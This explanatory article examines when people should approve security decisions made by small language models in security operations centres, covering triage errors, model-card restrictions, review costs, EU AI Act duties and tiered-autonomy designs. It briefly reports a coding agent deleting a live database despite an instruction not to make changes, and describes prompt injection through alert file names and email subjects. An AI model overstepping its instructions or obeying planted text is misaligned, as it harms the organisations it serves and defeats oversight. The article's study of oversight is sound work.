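# Human validation of security decisions made by small language models

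## Small language models and the decisions a security team makes

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's computer systems for attacks and responds to them. Detection software alerts the team to activity that may be an attack, and the team works out which alerts matter. Language models now do part of this work. Small language models, which are compact enough to run on the organisation's own machines, sort alerts, explain them and propose responses. Their makers often require human validation, meaning that a qualified person must check the output before it takes effect. Others would let the model act alone within set limits, or let it respond to an attack without waiting for anyone. How much human validation matters depends on which decision the model is making.

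### One alert, from detection to closure

Most alerts start with ordinary activity. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) describes an alert in which a mail server recorded a successful login to a user's account from an address inside the organisation's network. At this stage the login is only an event. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the US government's guidance on incident response, defines an event as any observable occurrence involving computing assets and includes login attempts among its examples.

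The mail server's log went to a SIEM (security information and event management system), which gathers logs from across the organisation, compares them with detection rules and lets analysts search them. One rule matched successful mail logins, so the SIEM raised an alert with a severity of 3 out of 15.

The next step is triage, in which a first-tier analyst, or a model in that role, either dismisses the alert as harmless or escalates it to someone who will investigate further. The alert alone rarely contains enough information to decide, so the analyst searches the SIEM for context. In this case, the search returned seven successful logins to the same account from one address in three minutes. That is too fast for a person typing and could mean that an attacker's script was using a stolen password, but a mail program that keeps reconnecting leaves the same trace. The logs showed no failed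 attempts, no logins from outside and nothing else to connect the account with an attack.

In this case, a group of language-model agents running on GPT-4.1, a large commercial model, did the triage. The first agent proposed labeling the logins an attack, with a stated confidence of 0.95. A second agent objected that there was little evidence, and a third correctly closed the alert. The same rule produced 433 of the 1,247 alerts in the test, and none of those 433 came from an attack.

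Suppose instead that the login had come from abroad after forty failed attempts. The first-tier analyst would escalate, and a second-tier analyst would trace what the account did next. If an intruder had taken over the account, the team would treat it as an incident. Nelson and colleagues define an incident, roughly, as something that is harming or about to harm the organisation's information or systems without lawful authority. The team would then move to containment, which means limiting the attack, for example by locking the account or isolating the computer from the network.

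*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements from one large SOC where about 0.01% of daily alerts, or one in ten thousand, were linked to a true attack. Tsegai and colleagues put the load on analysts at tens of thousands of alerts a day. These figures give a team good reason to want a machine to screen alerts first.

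### What counts as small

People usually measure a language model's size in parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. A model with more parameters needs more memory and more computation for each answer. Schmidt, Kaiser and Spiekermann, in *Language Models in Cybersecurity*, reproduce measurements for the Qwen1.5 family of models. The 7-billion-parameter version used about 11 gigabytes of graphics memory, while the 111-billion-parameter version used 65 and took seventeen times as long to finish the same test.

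Definitions of a small language model vary. Schmidt and colleagues acknowledge that no clear definition exists and draw the line by hardware. A small model runs on a consumer graphics card, and a large one needs a specialised card of the kind found in data centres. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) similarly defines a small model as one that fits on a common consumer device and answers fast enough for one user, which in 2025 included most models below 10 billion parameters. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025) gives a range of 1 to 12 billion, with some models reaching about 20 billion. *The Rise of Small Language Models in Healthcare* (2025), a survey, sets a ceiling of 7 billion and also mentions a relative definition, under which a small model is 10 to 100 times smaller than the largest of its day.

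These size limits will keep changing as hardware improves. For a SOC, the practical test is whether the model runs on equipment the organisation controls, and a limit of about 20 billion parameters fits that test. This limit includes all of CyberPal 2.0, a family of IBM security models with 4 to 20 billion parameters.

### Why security teams want one on their own machines

In the CyberPal paper, *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models*, Levi, Ohayon and colleagues (2026) argue that security logs hold private and sensitive information, and that rules on privacy and data location keep many enterprises from sending them to an outside provider. Cost also matters, because a SOC produces huge amounts of data and a commercial provider charges for each call. They also criticize the safety guardrails on commercial models, since an analyst who asks what a malicious script does can look much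 like someone who wants to write one.

CyberPal rivals some much larger commercial models on security-knowledge tests, which makes it plausible that a small model could replace a larger one. But Levi and colleagues work for the company that built the CyberPal models, and they support their claim about what enterprises require by citing other papers rather than surveying enterprises.

*VectraYX-Vision-1B* (2026), which describes a small security model that reads screenshots, gives a more basic reason. Analysts often work on machines with no outside connection or with tight restrictions on outgoing traffic, such as those they use to take malware apart, and they can't use a cloud service there.

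Cost is the weakest of these arguments. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) built a complete detection system for a simulated company. Its earlier stages filtered the data so heavily that only about 80 alerts a day reached the language model. Calls to Google's Gemini 4 cost about $2 over two days, while reserving a graphics processor for a local model cost about $190. At those prices, the local model breaks even at 95 times the volume, or roughly 7,600 alerts a day. A SOC that sends every raw alert to its model could easily exceed that volume. Tsegai and colleagues paid between 1.6 and 10.9 cents per alert for GPT-4.1, which would be $160 to $1,090 a day at 10,000 alerts. A SOC that filters first probably would not save money with a local model unless it already owns an idle processor. Privacy and isolation are reasons to use a local model at any volume.

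### Describing, dismissing, recommending, acting

A model in a SOC may do four different things with an alert: describe it, for instance by explaining what a long command does; dismiss it; recommend an action, such as locking an account; or carry out the action itself.

Description is the best documented of these in daily use. Ndichu and colleagues report on a field study in which 45 analysts put 3,090 queries to GPT-4 over ten months. The largest share of queries, 31%, concerned understanding, analysing or writing commands. The analysts mostly used the model to make sense of what they were looking at, and did not give it high-stakes decisions to make.

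In all four cases the model only produces text, and the software around it determines what that text does. The word "benign" on an analyst's screen only describes an alert, but it dismisses the alert if the software closes everything given that label. Likewise, "isolate this computer" is a recommendation until someone connects the model to a tool that carries out its instructions. This connection is now routine. A model can write a tool call, a short structured request that another program executes, and the VectraYX paper treats this ability as a hazard because it turns the model's text into action. An organisation can therefore move from advice to action by changing a setting, without changing the model or its answers.

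Wrong dismissals tend to be harder to notice than other mistakes. Dismissing an alert seems mild because it locks no one out and takes no computer off the network. But the alert may never be reviewed again, and if the activity was an attack, it continues. Other mistakes usually come to someone's attention. An analyst sees a needless escalation and can close it, and an employee whose account the model has wrongly locked will call. The SOC may learn of a wrong dismissal only when the damage appears.

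A security team would therefore want more evidence before dismissing an alert than before escalating it. Tsegai and colleagues looked for this pattern in five common designs for a language-model investigator, all running on GPT-4.1, and did not find it. The designs made between 0.86 and 1.25 times as many searches before dismissing an alert as before escalating one, and four of the five retrieved fewer records before dismissing.

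Wrongly dismissing an alert does not always mean losing the attack, because attacks often set off several alerts. Canale counts closed alerts and lost attacks separately. In three simulated runs, Gemini 4 closed 109 alerts that showed attack activity, but all 25 attacks whose detection depended on its verdicts stayed visible through other alerts. In three new runs, it lost four of 23 such attacks. This redundancy helps, but it comes from the detection system, and a SOC with thinner coverage would have less of it.

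### Counting the mistakes

A false positive is harmless activity judged to be an attack, and a false negative is a real attack judged to be harmless. The invented counts below are for a model that triages 1,000 alerts, 20 of which come from real attacks.

| | Model escalates | Model dismisses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real attack | 15 | 5 (false negatives) | 20 |
| Harmless activity | 35 (false positives) | 945 | 980 |
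| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of the model's attack verdicts that are right, here 15 of 50, or 30%. Recall is the share of real attacks that the model catches, here 15 of 20, or 75%. Researchers often combine the two into their harmonic mean, called F1, which is 0.43 in this case.

Other figures from the same table make the model look far better, even though it missed a quarter of the attacks. It is right about 960 of the 1,000 alerts, an accuracy of 96%, and 99.5% of its dismissals are correct. Accuracy is a poor measure of triage because a program that dismissed every alert would score 98% and catch no attacks.

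The two errors also differ in how much harm they do. A false positive wastes some of an analyst's time, whereas Ndichu and colleagues treat the damage from a suppressed attack as unbounded. They report that alert filters in live use are typically expected to keep the false-negative rate below 2%, compared with the 25% in the table. Lowering that rate usually means escalating more alerts, and because attacks are rare, most of the additional alerts will be false alarms. If one alert in ten thousand is real, a model that catches every attack and wrongly escalates just 1% of the harmless alerts will send analysts about 100 false alarms for each attack, giving it a precision of about 1%.

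### Rules, models and the place of the person

SOCs automated some decisions long before language models arrived. Many use playbooks, which are fixed sequences of steps that software runs when certain conditions hold. For example, a playbook might lock an account and notify its owner if the account logs in from a new country after twenty failed attempts. A person wrote that rule, anyone can read and test it, and the same input gives the same result each time. A manager who approves the rule has in effect approved every lock it triggers.

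Statistical systems that score alerts are harder to interpret, but Tsegai and colleagues point out that these systems also follow a set procedure and do not decide what else to look up when the evidence falls short. A language model with search tools does make that decision. In one design Tsegai's team tested, the model could make up to five searches, chose each one based on the last result, and decided when it had enough evidence. Nobody can list in advance the investigations such a model will carry out, and it may give different results when run again on the same alert. Canale found that a smaller Gemini model gave identical verdicts when it triaged 169 alerts a second time, while Gemini 4 could vary even on settings meant to remove randomness.

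A fixed policy and a model can work together. In Canale's system, the policy sends the riskiest alerts to analysts, and the model may close other alerts only if its reported confidence is at least 0.9. A manager can approve that policy once, but the model reaches new verdicts under it each time, so the organisation has to decide at what point a person gets involved in those verdicts.

Take a model that concludes that an intruder controls an account. Under human validation the lock waits until a qualified person has checked the conclusion and agreed. Under supervised autonomy the model locks the account at once, and an analyst who is watching can stop or reverse it. With review after the fact, someone examines the lock later, perhaps as part of a weekly sample, which can improve the next decision but comes too late for this one. (Published schemes cut the ground more finely, into levels of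 autonomy.)

The same arrangements work differently for dismissals. If a person validates every dismissal, they have to check 950 of the 1,000 alerts in the table above, which undoes much of the labour saving the model was supposed to provide. Under supervised autonomy, the analyst has little to supervise because closed alerts drop out of the queue. Later review depends on which alerts happen to be sampled. A random sample of 50 of the 950 closed alerts would contain none of the five missed attacks about three times in four.

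## The case for requiring a person to approve the decision

People who publish small security models have put this position in writing. They usually release a model with a model card, which sets out its purpose, test results and known weaknesses. In August 2025, Foundation AI, a team at the network-equipment company Cisco, released an 8-billion-parameter security model for organisations to run on their own machines. In the model card, *Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct* (2025), the team lists four uses under the heading of critical security decisions without human oversight and says it neither intends nor recommends any of them.

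The model should not make security decisions without human review, protect critical infrastructure such as a power grid without expert supervision, or have the last word on whether an organisation complies with security rules. It also should not repair vulnerabilities by itself without testing, though automated tests could meet that condition with no person involved.

Cisco also lists automating triage among the intended uses, which can be reconciled with the prohibitions if the model gathers the evidence and drafts a verdict, and an analyst decides. But the card doesn't define a critical decision, so a SOC can't tell whether closing a low-severity alert counts as one. The recommendations go further than the prohibitions. Cisco advises users to "always have qualified security professionals review model outputs before implementation", which is human validation in the full sense. A SOC that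 followed this advice literally would have an analyst check all 950 dismissals in the earlier example.

Cisco gives its reasons in the card's list of limitations. The training data ends on 10 April 2025, so by December 2026 the model was almost twenty months out of date, and it may not recognise vulnerabilities or attack methods that appeared in that time. Its coverage of specialised or proprietary products may be limited. It can't connect to other systems by itself, and it can't check whether its own output is true. Cisco also warns of "contextual blindness", which means the model may have difficulty identifying how an organisation's systems, users and data relate to one another.

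When a remote-administration program starts on forty computers at two in the morning, the cause could be an intruder or the IT department doing planned maintenance. A model without access to the maintenance calendar can describe the program correctly and still misjudge whether it is an attack. An analyst who works at the organization may be able to tell within seconds.

Besides human review, Cisco recommends connecting the model to current threat information, adding further checks on its output, and designing the surrounding software so that the model can do little harm.

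In January 2026 Cisco released a second version, trained to reason through a problem before answering. It scored 75% on a test of naming the type of weakness behind a vulnerability, up from 69% for the earlier model. Cisco's *Foundation-Sec-8B-Reasoning* (2026) still contains the same four restrictions, the same advice on review and the same data cutoff. Someone who favours human validation could defend this, since a six-point gain on a classification test doesn't show that the model can tell when it is wrong. But the unchanged wording may be general caution, and it is weak evidence of how risky this particular model is.

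### A hint for the analyst

Samuel Mulia built CyberSecQwen-4B, a model half the size of Cisco's, for a developer hackathon run by the chip maker AMD. Mulia trained it to assign vulnerabilities to standard categories of weakness and to answer multiple-choice questions about cyber threats. Mulia (2026) tells users on the model's page, *CyberSecQwen-4B*, to treat its output as "a triage hint, not a verdict" and to keep an analyst involved.

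The longer model card under the hackathon's account, *CyberSecQwen-4B* (2026), more specifically rules out using the model to automatically carry out repairs, add entries to a blocklist, lock accounts or take "any action whose reversal carries cost". The card for a smaller companion model, *Gemma4Defense 2B*, contains the same sentence. Mulia's own page for CyberSecQwen has a shorter version that rules out critical security decisions without qualified human review but does not mention the cost of reversal.

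The longer wording gives a SOC a test to apply to each action, although the test needs some interpretation. An administrator can unlock an account in a moment, but a nurse who was locked out of patient records for an hour has still lost an hour of access. Mulia names account lockouts, so the test presumably counts the harm done before an action is reversed as well as the effort of reversing it.

This test works poorly for dismissed alerts. Reopening a closed alert takes little effort, but nobody has a reason to do it. A SOC could argue from the prohibition alone that the model may close any number of alerts. The card narrows this gap by recommending qualified review for any operational use, such as routing tickets.

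The agreement between Cisco and Mulia is weaker evidence than it seems, because the two publishers probably did not reach their conclusions independently. Mulia's card uses many of Cisco's headings and repeats Cisco's main recommendation almost word for word.

### The argument and its support

Neither publisher sets out a full argument for human validation. The strongest version of one has five premises:

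1. The model has factual gaps. It lacks some facts that the decision depends on, and it states others wrongly.
2. The model cannot reliably detect those gaps, so a wrong answer can look just like a right one.
3. A wrong action or a wrong dismissal can be costly.
4. A qualified person who checks the output will catch enough errors to justify the time and the delay.
5. Someone must be answerable for the decision, and a model cannot be.

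If all five hold, a qualified person should approve the decision before it takes effect.

The cards most strongly support the claim about factual gaps. Besides general limitations, Mulia describes specific failures, such as the model calling Mimikatz, a tool for stealing login credentials, a "ransomware loader". An analyst who believed that might search for encrypted files while the intruder used stolen passwords to reach other computers. Mulia also tried 14 demonstration prompts and dropped seven after checking the answers for accuracy. Because this was an informal check on prompts Mulia chose, it can't be used to estimate an error rate for a SOC.

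Retrieval, which both publishers recommend, can fill some of these gaps. The software looks up current documents and gives them to the model along with the question, which can include details of a vulnerability disclosed last week. Retrieval helps less with local context, because an organisation may never have written down that, for example, its finance director always works from Lisbon in August. A person is therefore most needed when the decision depends on knowledge that only the staff have.

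Cisco supports the second premise by stating that the model can't verify its own output. But Mulia notes, without giving a measurement, that confidence drops for vulnerabilities disclosed after the training data ends. If the model's stated confidence does fall when it lacks the facts, the software could send uncertain cases to an analyst and let the others through. The premise would then justify reviewing only some outputs.

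Low confidence would be less useful against an attacker who sets out to deceive the model. In an attack called prompt injection, an attacker can hide instructions in text that appears in alerts, such as file names and email subjects, hoping the model will follow them. Mulia warns that training a model on security material does not make it resistant to this, and recommends separate protections. A person who looks at the original evidence has a better chance of noticing the planted text than one who reads only the model's summary.

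The cards give no figures for the harm that errors cause. Figures are hardly necessary for the worst errors, since isolating the wrong server can stop a business from working and missing an intruder can be worse. But the harm varies widely, and a rule that covers every decision requires the same approval for a needless password reset as for the shutdown of a payment system.

Much of the argument depends on the premise that reviewers catch a model's mistakes, which both publishers assume. Neither model card reports a test in which people checked the model's output, or defines who counts as qualified, how long a review should take or what evidence the reviewer should see. Testing the premise would require experiments with people.

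### When a review is worth its cost

A review pays for itself, on average, when

*p* × *c* × *L* > *R*

where *p* is the chance that the output is wrong, *c* is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects, *L* is the loss from an error that goes through, and *R* is the cost of one review, including any harm from the delay. A reviewer who overturns correct outputs adds a further cost, which this simple version leaves out.

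The earlier example of 1,000 alerts shows how much the value of human approval depends on the decision. Suppose the model would lock an account for each of the 50 alerts it escalates, a review takes five minutes, and the reviewer corrects 80% of the errors. Thirty-five of the locks would be mistakes. The reviewer would prevent 28 of them in a little over four hours, or about one for every nine minutes of work.

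Under the same assumptions, checking the 950 dismissals takes 79 hours and catches four of the five missed attacks, or about 20 hours per attack caught. If the reviewer corrects only 40% of the errors, each attack caught takes about 40 hours. Even 40 hours is worthwhile if the attack would have closed a hospital, but not if another alert would have exposed the same attack an hour later.

Approval is therefore much easier to justify for actions than for dismissals, even though a wrong dismissal may do more harm. In response, supporters of human validation could have analysts approve every containment action but only those dismissals that involve important systems or weak evidence. That policy would be sensible, but it is weaker than Cisco's recommendation, which includes the word "always".

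Many teams could not review every alert that a model dismisses. *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC* (Kelly, 2026) reports a survey by Dropzone AI, which found that 55% of alerts were never investigated or validated and that only 2% of organisations fully investigated every alert. Dropzone sells AI investigation software to SOCs, so it has a commercial interest in showing that analysts can't keep up. If its figures are even roughly right, though, the realistic alternative to letting a model dismiss an alert without review is often that nobody looks at the alert at all.

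A defender of human validation can reply that a wrong dismissal could mislead an investigator who returns to the alert later, because the activity is recorded as examined and found harmless. If nobody had opened the alert, the investigator could see that it was unexamined.

### Who is answerable

Neither publisher gives accountability as a reason for review, but it is the reason that would still apply if the models improved. Even if a model made fewer errors than an analyst, an employer could not discipline it, and a court could not question it about its decision. When an analyst approves isolating a server, a named person accepts responsibility and can later explain what evidence they had.

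People can be answerable for predictable decisions without approving each one, as a manager is for the locks that an approved playbook triggers. But a manager who lets a language model decide accepts responsibility for verdicts that nobody has yet seen.

Approval can also misplace responsibility. An analyst who has thirty seconds to approve a recommendation and sees only the model's summary has little control over the outcome. If the recommendation proves wrong, the analyst may take the blame for a decision that the software's designers and the staffing budget largely determined. Accountability is a reason to require human approval only if the reviewer has the time and evidence to challenge the recommendation and the authority to reject it.

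A publisher would have reason to put this restriction in its model card whatever the evidence showed, because it can point to the restriction if a customer lets the model lock accounts and it locks out a hospital ward. The restriction may still be good advice.

A model card is advice, and people are obliged to follow it only if an employer's policy, a contract or a law requires them to. Mulia released CyberSecQwen under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that does not restrict what people use the software for. A SOC that let the model lock users out of their accounts would be ignoring the card without breaching the licence.

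### What practitioners report

Security practitioners who use AI report problems that give them reason to want a check on it. The SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, surveyed 536 IT and security practitioners for its 2026 AI survey. According to Help Net Security's *The best defense against AI attacks*, 78% were actively using AI in their cybersecurity strategy, up from half the year before. The survey also found that 63% reported significant shortcomings in how AI detects or responds to threats, well above the previous year's share. The common problems were false positives, difficulty with new threats, and confident answers that proved wrong.

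Two-thirds of practitioners said AI guidance had misdirected them at least once in the past year, and 9% said this had happened more than twenty times. These figures support the claim that the tools make convincing mistakes. They aren't error rates, because they don't account for how often each person used AI. They also cover AI tools in general, so they can't show whether small models do worse than large ones.

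The survey is also limited as evidence about human validation, because practitioners can report being misdirected only after they discover the mistake. Their answers show that people discover some errors, sometimes after acting on them, but a survey of this kind can't count the errors that nobody noticed.

Matt Bromiley, an instructor at SANS, said that practitioners are comfortable letting AI classify threats or rank vulnerabilities, but much less comfortable letting it confirm that an attack is real or judge whether unusual behaviour is suspicious. This matches the cards' description of AI as an assistant, since practitioners keep the harder judgements for themselves.

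Bromiley's advice is less strict than Cisco's. Bromiley said analysts should learn how a tool tends to fail and should verify its output "in proportion to what being wrong costs you". By that standard, a suggested label for a vulnerability might need only a glance, while a recommendation to isolate a production server needs a proper investigation. Bromiley added that training can teach people how tools fail and what to verify before acting, but a lecture can't teach them how much to doubt a particular output. People learn that from practice. An experienced security analyst who has never worked with the model may therefore be less qualified to review it than the cards imply.

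### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which deals with human oversight, is the obvious place to look for a legal duty. It applies only to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. A system can be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by certain EU product laws (Annex I), or because it is used in a listed sensitive area such as employment, law enforcement or critical infrastructure (Annex III).

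Even for those systems, Article 14 generally does not require human validation. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the companies that supply the systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits and interpret its output. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse that output, and to stop the system safely. Supervised autonomy could meet those requirements in some cases, because the article requires oversight to be proportionate to the system's risk, autonomy and context.

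Article 14 requires prior approval in one case. When a remote biometric system identifies someone, for example by matching a face, at least two competent people must separately confirm the identification before the organisation acts on it. This rule has exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. The drafters evidently could have required prior approval for high-risk systems in general, but they did not.

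The article also requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's verdict with too little checking. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of that bias. A provider's warning may do little to reduce automation bias in an analyst whose employer expects a hundred approvals an hour.

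None of these oversight duties applies yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) describes an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products. The EU delayed the rules partly because the European standards bodies had twice missed their deadlines for the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance.

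When the rules do apply, they probably won't cover most SOC software. Critical infrastructure is the listed area closest to security work, and there the Act covers AI used as a safety component. Recital 55, part of the explanatory text that accompanies the Act, excludes components "intended to be used solely for cybersecurity purposes" (ai-act-law.eu, *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*).

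The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page applies this to electricity grids. In one of its examples, an AI system separate from the grid's control equipment watches the grid's communication networks for intrusions and alerts security staff. The Commission treats that system as not high-risk, but it does class as high-risk a system that looks for anomalies in the grid's operating data to support decisions about load distribution or shutdown.

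A model that can disconnect a controller in a substation would match neither example. Under the amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex, its classification depends on whether the provider intends the system to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. A provider that describes its product purely as a cybersecurity tool would have a good argument that the product falls outside the rules, even though a mistaken disconnection could cause physical harm. The law firm McCann FitzGerald notes in *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* that a system outside the critical-infrastructure category may still be high-risk under the rules on regulated products.

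These examples come from draft guidance and could change. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) state that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The AI Act does not require a person to approve each decision when an ordinary SOC uses a small model to triage alerts and lock accounts on office systems, though the SOC's customers, insurers or sector regulators could still require it. Cisco's restriction on protecting critical infrastructure without expert supervision is stricter than the Act in at least one respect, because it covers the grid-monitoring software that the Commission leaves out of the high-risk class.

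## The case for letting the model act within set limits

Cisco's model card applies one rule to everything its model produces. A rival view is that the need for approval should depend on the action. The same model could then search logs without an analyst's approval but would need it to shut down a payment system.

### Judging the action

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) places two agents built on the same model in different risk tiers because one books irreversible payments with little review and the other drafts internal memos. The paper sorts agents by how many steps they take between checks by a person, whether anyone can undo those steps, and how much they can affect if something goes wrong. More steps between checks mean more chances to make a mistake. If each step had an independent 1% chance of causing harm, an agent that took 50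 unchecked steps would have about a 40% chance of causing harm at least once.

*Security teams can give AI more room to act* (Gibson, 2026) reports a version of this view from Sasha Slankamenac, who leads AI work at the software firm Dariel. Slankamenac would let an AI system isolate a single laptop with little or no approval, but would give it less authority over actions that are harder to reverse, affect more of the organisation or change who has access to what, and would prohibit some actions. Slankamenac wants business leaders to decide which processes the organisation must keep running. They would also have to accept that perhaps 1 or 2% of automatic actions will be mistakes that someone must reverse by hand.

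Government guidance is moving in the same direction. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's technology regulator IMDA, covers agents built on small models as well as large ones. It treats continuous human oversight of every workflow as impractical at scale and recommends human approval at significant points, such as before high-stakes or irreversible actions. Joint guidance from the US and Australian cyber agencies also calls for human oversight of high-impact or irreversible actions, according to A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems*.

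CyberScoop reports that the joint guidance also requires the system's designers, not the agent, to decide which actions need approval. Otherwise, a model that misjudged an alert could also misjudge whether anyone should check its conclusion. Some designs come close to breaking this requirement. *An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) defines three tiers of approval, but the main agent assigns each decision to a tier, partly based on how severe and how certain a finding is. A mistake about either could send the decision to the wrong tier.

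### Two scales of autonomy

*A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) proposes five levels of autonomy, modelled on the scale for self-driving cars. At Level 0, analysts do everything by hand. At Level 1, software ranks alerts and suggests actions. At Level 2, it prepares a response but waits for an analyst's approval before a critical step, such as isolating an important server. At Level 3, it blocks addresses and isolates computers by itself while analysts supervise. At Level 4, it handles whole incidents, and analysts audit them periodically.

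A formula sets the amount of autonomy, *A*:

*A* = 1 − (λ₁*C* + λ₂*R*)(1 − *T*)

Here *C* is the complexity of the task, *R* is its risk and *T* is the analysts' trust in the system, each between 0 and 1, and the two λs are weights. If complexity and risk are both 0.8, each weight is 0.5 and trust is 0.4, then *A* is 0.52, which falls in Level 2. If trust rises to 0.9, *A* becomes 0.92, which is Level 4, although the action is as dangerous as before. With complete trust, *A* is 1 whatever the risk, so the formula departs from the view that the action should determine the level. It also has no separate term for reversibility.

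Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, also uses five levels but assigns them mainly by the properties of the action. At Level 2 the machine acts only after a person approves the action. At Level 3, a form of supervised autonomy, it acts alone within an "envelope", a class of actions that an accountable person has authorised in advance. Ghanem limits the envelope to reversible actions with bounded consequences. A supervisor can halt the machine and later audits a sample of its actions. At Level 4 people learn of the action afterwards or not at all.

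Ghanem uses five criteria to set the highest level an action may reach:

- how much harm a wrong action would do
- whether, and how fast, someone can undo it
- whether the decision must come sooner than a competent person could review it
- whether something independent of the model can check the result
- whether an attacker can influence the information the model uses

Ghanem considers reversibility the most important, because an error that can be undone leaves only the expense of fixing it. In one of Ghanem's examples, a coding agent deleted a company's live database in 2025 despite an explicit instruction not to make changes. The company was able to reverse the deletion because it had stored a snapshot of the data.

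Ghanem's assignment rule is looser than the definition of Level 3. When time is short, the rule allows an action that either is reversible or can be independently checked. Read literally, the rule would let a machine take an irreversible step if the step passed the check. A SOC that always wants to require reversibility would have to write that into its own policy.

The two frameworks also use "human in the loop" differently. Ghanem reserves it for Level 2, where the action waits for approval, and describes the supervisor at Level 3 as "on the loop". Mohsin and colleagues label their own Level 3 "Human-in-the-Loop", although the software acts first and analysts step in only for exceptions. A product with "a human in the loop" could therefore offer human validation or only supervised autonomy. A buyer can find out which by asking whether the action waits for a person's approval.

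Neither framework shows how well its levels work in practice. Ghanem hypothesizes that, when there are many actions, auditing a sample will catch more errors than having people approve each one, but reports no experiment.

### A system with three tiers

*SENTINEL-RL* (Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild, 2026) describes a system for stopping lateral movement, in which an intruder who controls one computer uses stolen credentials to reach others. The system raises an alert when a computer makes more than 25 login attempts within ten seconds. It retrieves a map of everything on the network within two connections of the suspect computer, and a neural network condenses the map into 64 numbers.

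A separate decision program, which the researchers trained by rewarding correct verdicts, then chooses among five moves. Four look up more information, for example in the firewall or the user directory, and the fifth ends the investigation with a verdict. The program can't reach a verdict until it has evidence from at least two sources. A locally run language model with 8 billion parameters explains the result to the analyst, and a component called the critic checks that the recommendation cites enough evidence.

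What happens next depends on the action:

- **Read-only steps**, such as retrieving logs, run automatically.
- **Reversible containment**, such as quarantining an inbox, runs automatically once the critic accepts the reasoning.
- **Irreversible action** waits until an analyst clicks to approve it.

The system must also write a script for undoing each action it proposes. Before containing a threat, it tries the action on a simulated copy of the network, which should reveal mistakes such as cutting off the only server that other computers use to find addresses.

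The median time from the first warning sign to a recommendation on the analyst's screen was 6.33 seconds. Detecting the burst of logins took 2.31 seconds and writing the explanation took 3.78, which left about a quarter of a second for everything else. A reversible action could in principle begin after about two and a half seconds, because it does not need the explanation. Vallabhaneni and colleagues describe the 6.3-second cycle as including human approval, but their breakdown includes no time for a person to read the recommendation or decide.

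*Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (Vandeventer, Imrem and Wild, 2026) cites the system as evidence that a language model should explain decisions while another kind of model makes them. It repeats the original paper's claim that the decision took under 100 milliseconds, although the relevant stages add up to 170. The difference would hardly matter to a SOC. But Wild is an author of both papers, so the later one does not independently confirm that the design works.

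The critic is more of a concern. It finished in 0.07 seconds on a machine without graphics processors, which is too little time for a language model of this size to write even a short sentence. The check may be as simple as counting the sources cited. If so, it could confirm that evidence exists without judging whether the evidence supports the action. The critic and the simulation are the main safeguards before a reversible containment action takes effect.

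The paper is also inconsistent about whether that middle tier exists. One passage allows reversible containment to run automatically, while others require a person to approve any change to the infrastructure. If a person must approve every change, then humans validate all containment and only the system's investigation is autonomous. *An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture* is clearer, since it requires an analyst to countersign even reversible containment.

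People who agree to use reversibility as the test can still disagree about which actions are reversible. Vallabhaneni and colleagues classify disconnecting a computer as irreversible, but Slankamenac gives isolating one as an example of an action that is easy to undo. Both could be right, depending on the computer. An analyst can reconnect an office laptop in minutes, but a disconnected database server may need hours of repair.

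The researchers tested the decision program on eight days of recorded logins from Los Alamos National Laboratory that were held out of training. Its attack verdicts were right 91% of the time, and it caught 87% of the labelled attack events. These results cover only detection. None of the program's five moves is a containment action, and the evaluation did not measure whether automatic containment would have been correct. The tiers are therefore a reasonable design but still untested.

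### Rules decide and the model advises

*Design and Evaluation of a Controlled Post-Alert Incident Orchestration and Response Subsystem* (Huynh, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for schools and universities that gives the language model even less authority. It handles four kinds of alert: attempts to overwhelm a service, password guessing, exploits and suspicious scans.

Fixed rules first set an alert's severity and choose a playbook based on the kind of alert and how often the activity occurs. The software also checks the source address against a whitelist of addresses it must never block. A high-risk alert can lead to immediate containment if the organisation's policy allows it. A medium-risk alert waits for an administrator's approval, and a low-risk one goes on a watchlist, where repeated activity can raise its priority.

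The language model, a version of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, receives the alert and a fixed reference entry for that kind of attack, and writes advice. A validator then compares the advice with the evidence and the rules. If the model labels a medium-risk alert critical, the validator restores "medium", and if the model fails to answer, the system uses the reference entry. Just before blocking an address, the software checks the whitelist again. Blocks can expire automatically, and an administrator can reverse them. If the system crashes during a block, it restarts by checking whether the firewall already has the new rule, rather than repeating the action. If the check is inconclusive, the system leaves the case for a person.

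"High risk" here refers to the danger of the attack, so the most serious alerts may get no human review before containment. Vallabhaneni and colleagues use "high-stakes" for the danger of the response, so those actions wait for a person. Both policies can make sense, because the system Huynh's team built can only block or slow traffic from an address. But a SOC that automated every response to a high-risk alert could automate the most disruptive ones.

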